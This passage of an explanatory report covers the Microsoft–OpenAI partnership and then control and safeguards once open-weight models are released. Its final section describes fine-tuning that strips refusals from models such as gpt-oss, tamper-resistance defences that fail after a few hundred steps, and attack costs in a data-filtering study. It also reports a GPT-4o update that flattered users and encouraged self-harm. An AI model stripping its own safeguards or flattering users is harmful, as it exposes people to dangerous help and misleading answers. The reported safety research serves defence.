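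In the much shorter April 2026 announcement, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Microsoft would keep its licence to "OpenAI IP for models and products through 2032". The licence almost certainly still covers the models' weights, because the October text treated weights as separate from research. Neither company mentioned research methods in April.

### Exclusivity and cloud hosting

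Nadella testified that although Microsoft's licence was exclusive, OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology, which is why both companies could sell access to the same models. The exclusivity stopped OpenAI from giving a similar licence to Amazon, Google or anyone else until April 2026.

An exclusive licence is also worth much less if the owner publishes the weights. In October 2025 the companies announced that OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria", but they did not publish the criteria. OpenAI had already published gpt-oss by then, so it is unclear how much the earlier contract restricted it. Still, the provision suggests that a developer that has licensed its weights to a partner may need that partner's agreement to publish them.

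Storing a model's weights and running the model for its developer does not by itself give a cloud provider the right to put the model into its own products. OpenAI has used several clouds, and none of the announcements suggests that Amazon or Google got a licence like Microsoft's.

Azure was originally OpenAI's only cloud provider. By 2025 Microsoft had only a right of first refusal, which gave it the first chance to supply any new computing capacity. OpenAI was already using Google's cloud by that summer, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). In October Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon Web Services.

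Microsoft kept an important part of its cloud exclusivity, although Fortune reported at the time that the company had given it up. OpenAI could put products such as ChatGPT on any cloud, but its API had to stay on Azure until AGI. The only announced exception was for US government national security customers, who could get the API through any cloud.

The line between an API and other products soon became awkward. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, as part of a new partnership. In their *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026), issued the same day, the companies described Azure as the exclusive home of "stateless" APIs. A stateless API keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software has to resend any earlier conversation each time. The companies said that any stateless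 API requests arising from the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

The April terms removed the problem by letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new products launch on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support the capabilities they need and chooses not to.

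OpenAI is still a major Microsoft customer. Early in 2026, Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, of which 45%, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. OpenAI's share was more than twenty times what Microsoft had invested in the company.

### Embedded staff and major decisions

Microsoft's right to place staff inside OpenAI fits with its interest in know-how. The people who worked on training runs may know why one succeeded and another failed, which a file of weights doesn't show. Nadella testified that Microsoft had the right to embed 20 employees and would later be entitled to embed one for every ten OpenAI employees. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, Microsoft could embed 500. The *Piedmont Exedra* does not report when the larger entitlement begins, and the companies did not mention embedded staff in October 2025 or April 2026.

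Microsoft also gained a say in how OpenAI was run. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court documents, describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so the other investors could not outvote it.

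This was only a power to block. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" there. Nadella described a right to take part in major decisions that affected how Microsoft sold the technology, which sounds narrower than the list in the memo.

The veto became valuable in 2025. Wetter confirmed that OpenAI could not become a public benefit corporation without Microsoft's approval. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year, which must have strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position. Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI and uncapped returns, but gave up its right of first refusal over cloud contracts.

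Microsoft's old veto depended on its share of the money invested in a partnership, which OpenAI has since replaced with a corporation. The companies have not announced whether Microsoft kept any of its approval rights.

### Revenue share and equity

Microsoft's shares give it a claim on OpenAI's future value. The revenue share pays it sooner, whether or not OpenAI makes a profit.

Since April 2026, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap. The announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap. GeekWire cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that puts the cap at $38 billion. Quartz (2026) reported testimony that Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue over the whole relationship.

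Before October 2025, OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn, so that anything above the limit would go to its non-profit parent. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted it was very constraining. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. According to the testimony, a footnote added an increase of 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double the figure in four years.

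The October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped returns with ordinary equity. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, and would have been 32.5% without the new investors in OpenAI's latest funding rounds. The companies valued the stake at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for all of OpenAI.

The non-profit foundation has a slightly smaller stake than Microsoft, at 26%, according to The Next Web, but *Fortune* reported that it still controls the company. Microsoft therefore cannot run OpenAI despite its larger stake, and its access to any weights depends on the licence, not its shares.

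### What the AGI clause was for

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit with a mission to make sure that AGI benefited all of humanity. It licensed to Microsoft only what it developed before AGI, since permanent rights to everything would have included AGI. That way, it could use the money from its early models to pay for research and still decide what to do with AGI. Brockman said in 2019 that the point of licensing was "to fund our efforts to build AGI, so we can fulfill our mission".

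According to TechRepublic, only OpenAI's board could decide whether AGI had been reached. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a harsher result in which Microsoft's commercial rights became "null and void". OpenAI's 2019 promise to license "pre-AGI technologies" fits TechRepublic's version better, since a model does not stop being pre-AGI when a stronger one appears.

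Willison also quotes a scenario the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined in 2023. In it, OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, cuts ties with them and goes back to working for humanity. The investors complain, but they have no legal recourse because they agreed to the terms.

### Why the clause was hard to apply

The first problem was the 2019 contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Lawyers could argue for years over almost every part of it. It's unclear whether "most" work means most jobs, most tasks or most wages, whether physical work counts, or whether the system has to beat an average worker or an expert.

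OpenAI's board, which would decide whether the company had reached AGI, also had an interest in the answer. Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI regain control of its most valuable technology, and Microsoft, its largest investor, would have had good reason to dispute the decision. The board had a public mission to protect, but outsiders would have had difficulty telling whether it had declared AGI for that reason or for money.

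The companies reportedly added a financial test for AGI in 2023. According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

Profit is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something else. A company might earn $100 billion from a very popular product that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI and give much of the benefit away. The reported test was whether systems had "the ability to generate" the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

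The financial test also made the clause more protective of Microsoft. Under the 2019 idea, OpenAI could withhold AGI from Microsoft even if Microsoft had earned very little. Under the financial test, OpenAI first had to have systems capable of paying its early investors in full. If Smith's $92 billion and the reported $100 billion count the same kind of return, most of that money would have gone to Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore have lost much less when the clause took effect than under the 2019 idea.

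In October 2025 the companies gave an independent panel of experts the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the announced terms, OpenAI declares AGI and the panel then verifies it, although GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration. The panel's role prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights on its own. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts or exactly what definition of AGI the panel would use. In February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition had not changed.

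By then the leaders of both companies had cast doubt on the idea. Nadella had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder pointed out. OpenAI had also written that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That may well describe how AI develops more accurately, but it makes it harder to decide when a contract should change.

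### What the April 2026 terms changed and left open

The October agreement had already ensured that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products after a declaration of AGI. But a verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its rights to research methods and the payments it received from OpenAI.

In April the companies dropped exclusivity altogether and made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley and Willison both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. That is clearly right for exclusivity and payments. But the quoted phrase applies only to the payments, and the companies did not mention the research rights or the limits on using OpenAI's IP to build AGI.

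The research rights could still run until AGI or through 2030, as they did under the October terms. The companies may instead have fixed the date at 2030 or ended the rights early. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, which favours the October terms. But keeping those terms would mean keeping an expert panel on AGI mainly to decide when one set of rights expires, and the companies said the new agreement was meant to simplify things.

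The announcements also do not specify what Microsoft must do with its copies of the weights after 2032. It might have to delete them, or it might be allowed to keep running older models in existing products. The answer also matters for any model Microsoft has fine-tuned from OpenAI's weights, because the new weights would contain much of OpenAI's work.

OpenAI has since filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, CBS News reported in June 2026 in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Companies going public in the United States normally have to describe their most important contracts to investors, so the public version of the filing is the best place to look for the missing terms.

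## What Microsoft's access has meant in practice

By late 2023 Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models and a right to block some corporate decisions, but no vote on OpenAI's board. That November the board dismissed Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, then agreed within five days to take him back. This episode is the best evidence of how much power Microsoft's access gave it over the company.

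### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors voted on 16 November to fire Altman and announced the decision the next day. They had come to distrust him, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Two of their complaints involved Microsoft. Altman had told them that the safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He had also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

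Nadella testified at the Musk trial that he had no warning of Altman's dismissal. He thought a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He asked board members for their reasons but could not get a clear answer.

Nadella had no formal way to reverse the decision. Microsoft's known approval rights covered matters like mergers and restructuring, not the choice of chief executive. But he could make Altman's removal do serious damage to OpenAI. On 20 November he announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president in protest, would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised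 a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted one.

Microsoft's rights and computers made this threat much more credible. Staff who went to Google or founded a new company would have had to start again without OpenAI's code or weights. Microsoft already had a licence to the models and owned the supercomputers that ran them, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of its work fairly quickly. It is unclear how much, because Microsoft's contract at the time reportedly barred it from using OpenAI's research to pursue AGI alone. Still, the directors risked losing almost everyone who knew how to improve the models, even though OpenAI would keep its weights and charter.

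The directors gave way. Microsoft's offer strengthened the revolt against them but probably didn't start it. At one meeting, Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

The job offers also protected Microsoft. Nadella testified that he feared OpenAI's employees would leave en masse, and that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

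Microsoft then had some say in who joined the new board. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella objected to two possible directors, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Microsoft also took a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

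### "Below them, above them, around them"

During the crisis, the journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Nadella for a New York magazine podcast. If OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, he said, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He added, "We are below them, above them, around them."

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read this as a description of control and asked Nadella about it at the trial. Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology. According to The American Bazaar, he said he was trying to tell customers "that they can count on us" and that products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant would keep working whatever happened at OpenAI. He said that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its stake in the technology: "It all just doesn't disappear." *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026)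 cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nadella described the agreement as giving Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not control over the company.

Nadella had an obvious reason to choose the milder reading in court, where Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping to corrupt a charity. But that reading fits the circumstances, because Microsoft's customers had built products on OpenAI's models and needed to know that the service would continue.

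The original claim was largely true of the models that existed in November 2023, because Microsoft could go on running GPT-4 on its own computers. It was less true of future models. If Microsoft had possessed "all the capability", Nadella would not have been so anxious to hire the people who built the models.

His explanation also leaves out how the rights strengthened Microsoft's negotiating position. A partner that can survive a company's collapse has much less to fear from confronting that company's board, even if it cannot give the board orders.

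### How Microsoft depended on OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Nadella called the investment in OpenAI a "one-way door". He testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. This was the background to his 2022 email about not wanting Microsoft to become IBM.

Even within Microsoft, only a few teams could see the models' code and weights, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times.

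Microsoft and OpenAI also sometimes disagreed about what OpenAI had to hand over. The *New York Times* reported in October 2024 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had yelled at an OpenAI employee on a video call because he thought OpenAI was delivering new technology too slowly. Some OpenAI staff complained that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the procedure the companies had agreed on.

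A larger dispute followed in 2025, when OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, for about $3 billion. Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's intellectual property, and Microsoft sold a competing product, GitHub Copilot. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology and that the two companies were at a standoff. The purchase collapsed the next month.

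These press reports relied on unnamed sources, but they suggest that a right to research methods is harder to enforce than a right to weights. OpenAI can deliver a model's weights as a file, and Microsoft can test whether the file works. With research methods, Microsoft may not know what to ask for, and OpenAI's researchers can be slow or unhelpful in explaining them.

### Who decided when a model was safe to use

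Once Microsoft had a model, OpenAI had trouble controlling how Microsoft used it. The companies had tried to deal with this through their joint safety committee, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product.

Microsoft bypassed this process in India, where it tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before the board had approved it, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

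Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told the *New York Times* that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI had warned Microsoft beforehand that the chatbot might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. It was soon telling users that it wanted to be human.

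In the Bing launch, the two companies disagreed about a product that Microsoft was entitled to release. The India test is more serious, because the companies had agreed on a review and Microsoft did not wait for it. Neither is known to have caused serious harm, but both show that OpenAI could not count on holding back a model once Microsoft had a copy. OpenAI could object or threaten to enforce the contract, but that was difficult because Microsoft also supplied all of its computers.

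Microsoft's power also extended to one of OpenAI's safety promises. OpenAI's charter says that if a rival that shares its values gets close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help that rival. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, made this promise his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI has never tried to carry out the promise, so Microsoft has had no occasion to use the veto.

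### What the competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority began looking into the partnership in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return. British merger law recognises several degrees of control. The lowest is material influence, where one company can significantly affect another's policy. The next is de facto control, where it determines that policy without owning a majority of the shares. A move from the first to the second can count as a merger, which the authority may investigate and, if necessary, block.

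In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power. Without a change of control there was no merger to review, so it closed the case. It also made clear that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, because it had never examined that question.

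Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had published a broader report that January on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of their partners' revenue, rights to be consulted, exclusivity and some forms of control. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it hard for developers to switch clouds and could give the investors sensitive technical and business information that competitors lacked. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

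The British finding fits the evidence from November 2023 well. Microsoft could not choose OpenAI's chief executive, but it could help make the board's choice unworkable. Both authorities were examining the older contracts, which gave Microsoft exclusive rights and a stronger position as OpenAI's cloud provider. The changes of October 2025 and April 2026 have probably reduced its influence.

### Musk's case against Microsoft

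Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated an estimated $38 million to it, sued in 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a non-profit into a commercial business, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them. Musk asked the judge to remove both men from OpenAI, undo its 2025 restructuring and return "wrongful gains" to the non-profit. His damages expert at first estimated those gains at up to $134 billion.

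To hold Microsoft liable, Musk had to show that it had known about a breach and helped with it, not that it controlled OpenAI. GeekWire's *Jury finds Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI and Microsoft* describes a central exhibit, an email from March 2018, the year before Microsoft invested in OpenAI. In it, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

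Scott testified that he wrote the email as a sceptic assessing a deal and was thinking of another donor, Reid Hoffman. Microsoft's lawyer said the company took the time to get answers before it invested. The email shows that a senior executive saw the tension between OpenAI's origins and its plans, but not that he thought anyone was breaking a legal duty.

Musk's lawyers also got Nadella to concede that he knew of no full-time employees at OpenAI's non-profit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. He answered that the partnership had created one of the largest non-profits in the world, which is true if size is measured by the value of its shares in OpenAI.

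A tweet from September 2020 was decisive in Musk's case. After Microsoft licensed GPT-3, he wrote that OpenAI seemed "essentially captured by Microsoft". He had three years to sue from when he learned of the alleged breach, and Microsoft's lawyers argued that the tweet proved he had known about it long before 2024. The tweet would have helped Musk argue that Microsoft had too much power, but it became the best evidence that he had sued too late.

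On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to agree that Musk had filed his main claims too late. The jurors therefore did not need to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

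He was right that the court had not ruled on the substance. Microsoft won, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether its money and licence had pulled OpenAI away from its charitable purpose. The trial added to the public's understanding of the partnership mainly through the testimony and documents it brought out.

### From Phi to MAI

Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its main products, but it also used other developers' models, including OpenAI's, to make its own. It trained its small Phi models by distillation from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. Microsoft has published weights from the Phi family, so people can download models distilled from OpenAI's closed ones. In 2025 it also released MAI-DS-R1, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

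A company that wants to be independent cannot rely on distillation indefinitely, because a distilled model needs a stronger teacher, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs only through 2032. Microsoft also gives a technical reason, arguing that a model trained on another developer's outputs inherits that developer's design choices and does less well on unfamiliar tasks, which makes its behaviour harder to steer.

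In June 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model built without distillation or fine-tuning from anyone else's. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.) MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained it in four main steps:

1. It trained a base model on 30 trillion tokens, mostly written by people, and then on another 3.55 trillion. Over half of this data was computer code.
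2. It made three copies and trained each by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. One specialised in science and mathematics, another in coding and using software tools, and the third mainly in being helpful and safe.
3. It distilled the three specialists into a single model.
4. It used more reinforcement learning to improve that model's safety and style and to reduce unnecessary refusals.

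Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) advertised "zero distillation", which meant no distillation from other companies' models. Microsoft did distill from its own models.

Microsoft also promised customers a "clean and commercially licenced data lineage", which is harder to accept. The company collected about 1.2 trillion web pages itself and drew billions more from Common Crawl, a public web archive that gives users no rights to the material it stores. Avoiding distillation protects Microsoft from a dispute with OpenAI over what its models learned, but does not settle what Microsoft owes the people who wrote those pages.

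MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.6% and its larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.8%. Microsoft's model was weaker on graduate-level science and on coding tasks that require many steps.

This was a respectable start, but it came almost six years after Microsoft got its copy of GPT-3 and about 21 months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In that time Microsoft had OpenAI's weights, some of its know-how and a great many computers. Part of the delay arose because Microsoft chose to put OpenAI first and its contract kept it from freely pursuing AGI until October 2025. Even so, its progress suggests that having another company's weights does little to speed up training better ones.

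Microsoft's own models can reduce its dependence on other developers' models even before they match the best. By July 2026, it was using them instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of apps including GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook, as Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* objected that Copilot customers were getting weaker AI for the same price. It cited independent tests that put Microsoft's MAI models well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and criticised Microsoft for comparing its models mostly with its rivals' smaller ones.

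The next set of models, in November, partly met that objection because Microsoft compared MAI Code 2 with much stronger rivals than it had chosen before. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reported that the model reached 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. For Microsoft, which pays to answer an enormous number of routine requests, a slightly weaker model at a small fraction of the cost may be the better choice.

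### MAI weights that stay in Azure

Because Microsoft owns its models outright, it can also decide who else may have the weights. In November 2026 it began offering MAI Licensed Weights, which lets companies adapt an MAI model. Dobler (2026) reported in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* that customers may run the adapted model only in Azure. According to Maldonado (2026) in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, the model runs in the customer's own Azure account, and Microsoft does not publish the weights. The telecoms company AT&T used the offer to cut its costs by a factor of 50.

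Unlike an ordinary API, this lets a customer change the model itself, and the customer does not have to share the adapted version with Microsoft's other customers. Companies with a narrow, repetitive task stand to gain the most, because they can replace a large general model with a small one trained for that task.

But these customers get much less than Microsoft got from OpenAI. Microsoft could run OpenAI's models on its own machines, which is why Nadella could promise in 2023 that Microsoft's products would survive OpenAI's collapse. An MAI customer's copy sits in Microsoft's data centres, and the customer cannot move it to Amazon or to its own servers if the two fall out. Microsoft could presumably shut the model off, though its right to do so depends on the contract.

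At the June launch, Microsoft had promised developers that "Only you control the resulting model." It had also announced that its models would be available through two smaller hosting companies, Fireworks and Baseten, where developers could tune the weights directly. The Azure-only condition on the new licences is more restrictive. A customer may be the only one allowed to use its adapted model, but it doesn't fully control that model if another company decides where it can run.

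Keeping the weights in Azure reduces the risk of a leak like Mistral's. It also guarantees that Microsoft gets paid for computing as long as the customer uses the model.

### Whether Microsoft supports open models to sell cloud services

Microsoft signed an industry letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. The Decoder thought the company's motive was obvious. Microsoft earns money from Azure whichever model a customer runs there, and a wide choice of models gives customers less reason to go to another cloud. Cheap open models also reduce what Microsoft has to pay OpenAI and Anthropic. If many developers share the market, none is likely to become strong enough to threaten Azure or Windows.

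Much of Microsoft's conduct supports this view. It has kept most of its MAI models closed, and the main exception, MAI-DS-R1, is a version of a model that DeepSeek had already published. It also builds products on other companies' open weights. The latest version of its Decision model, which makes quick choices inside other software, is based on Google's Gemma 4, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026). The letter also defended distillation, which Microsoft had used to make Phi, as a legitimate way to build AI.

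Microsoft sells computing power, so it benefits when models are cheap and plentiful, but that does not make its arguments for open weights wrong. Its customers may want the same things it does, including lower prices and less dependence on OpenAI. Open weights also carry a risk for Microsoft, because a company that adapts Gemma on Azure can move the result to a cheaper cloud. Microsoft seems willing to accept that risk with models that other developers paid to train, but it has not been willing to do so with most of its own.

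## What changes when weights are published

Microsoft keeps its MAI weights in Azure, so it can update a model or cut off a customer. A developer that publishes weights gives up both powers. Some of its control passes to the people and companies that handle the weights next, and some disappears.

### Who controls a model after release

Suppose a developer uploads a new model to Hugging Face. The developer has decided what the model learned, how to test it and whether to release it. Hugging Face now decides who may download the file, what information to show beside it and which versions to take down. Someone else downloads the weights, fine-tunes them for medical work and uploads the result. A software company builds a product on that version, rents a cloud provider's computers to run it and sells it to hospitals. Hospital staff decide what to ask it and whether to act on the answers.

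Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. He thinks the debate over open weights pays too much attention to the release. For example, a model can write a command that would delete a database, but the permissions set by the product's builder determine whether the command runs.

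| Who | What they control | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, safety tests, documentation, how and when to release | Require tests, or delay or block the release |
| Hosting site | Access to downloads, security checks, information about a model's origin | Require identity checks and removal of dangerous versions |
| Person who modifies the model | Changes to the weights, and whether to share them | Penalise people who publish harmful versions |
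| Cloud provider | Who may use its computers, and what it logs | Require identity checks and monitoring for misuse |
| Company that builds a product | The data and tools the model can reach, and which actions need human approval | Set safety rules for the product |
| User | The requests, and what happens with the answers | Penalise deliberate misuse |

Once a model's weights are published, nobody in the table can withdraw it from everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

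Nobody can monitor all the copies either. Cloud providers and software companies can monitor their own users, but a model running on a private machine may leave no record that anyone else can see. The original developer can only look for hints, such as altered versions on public sites, or attempts to misuse its own API that people might repeat on downloaded copies.

No one can force an update either. If the developer in the example discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, it can publish corrected weights. But the person who made the medical version would have to repeat the fine-tuning, and the software company would have to test and install the new model. Either could decide not to. Drupal has a similar problem with security flaws. Its security team keeps a flaw private until a fix is ready, then tells site owners to upgrade.

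A single decision can cover every copy of a model only until its weights are released. After that, the main remaining places to act are the sites that host the model and the companies that deploy it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026). Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, develops the open-weight GLM models.

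Hosting sites can only partly control how published models are shared. Restrictions on the original model often don't carry over when someone uploads an altered version, and the sites have trouble finding models that break their rules. Cloud providers have more control over the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because most people can only use them through a host. If a model is small enough to run on a laptop, people can use it without a host that could oversee them.

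### Why safeguards do not survive release

A closed model usually runs on the developer's servers alongside separate programs, which may check each request before the model receives it and each answer before the user sees it. These programs aren't part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published filters for their open-weight models. These help honest companies build safer products and prevent some accidents, but anyone can leave them out.

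The refusals developers train into a model come with the download, but fine-tuning can remove them. According to earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning rarely alters a model's capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there, and a little more training can bring them back.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's own model, gpt-oss, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell close to 0%, and it did as well as before on tests of general ability. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose.

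When a developer publishes a model's weights, only one person needs the skill to disable its safeguards, because others can download the altered version. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by training models to resist later fine-tuning or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The inventors of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, even the best fail after several hundred fine-tuning steps, and the more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

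Part of the problem is that each team has chosen its own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to set a common standard by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some of them with added defences.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If fine-tuning can uncover knowledge already in the weights, the obvious remedy is to keep that knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

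Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to about 8% of the main training data. A small AI model could then review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. For most of the data, the researchers skipped that review and discarded every flagged document, because they would rather lose some harmless biology than miss something dangerous. Even with the review, filtering would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

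The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested their models without showing them the choices.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the blocked topics and performed as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning on biology papers related to the blocked topics, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly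 broke the safeguards added after training.

That is a big improvement on several hundred steps, but it is still not a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost under $150 even at $4 an hour per chip, twice what Hyperstack charged for its older H100s. O'Brien and colleagues admit that computing is not much of a barrier and suggest that data may be a better one. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might require rarer expertise. They don't know how much of this data an attacker would need.

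Filtering also failed in several ways:

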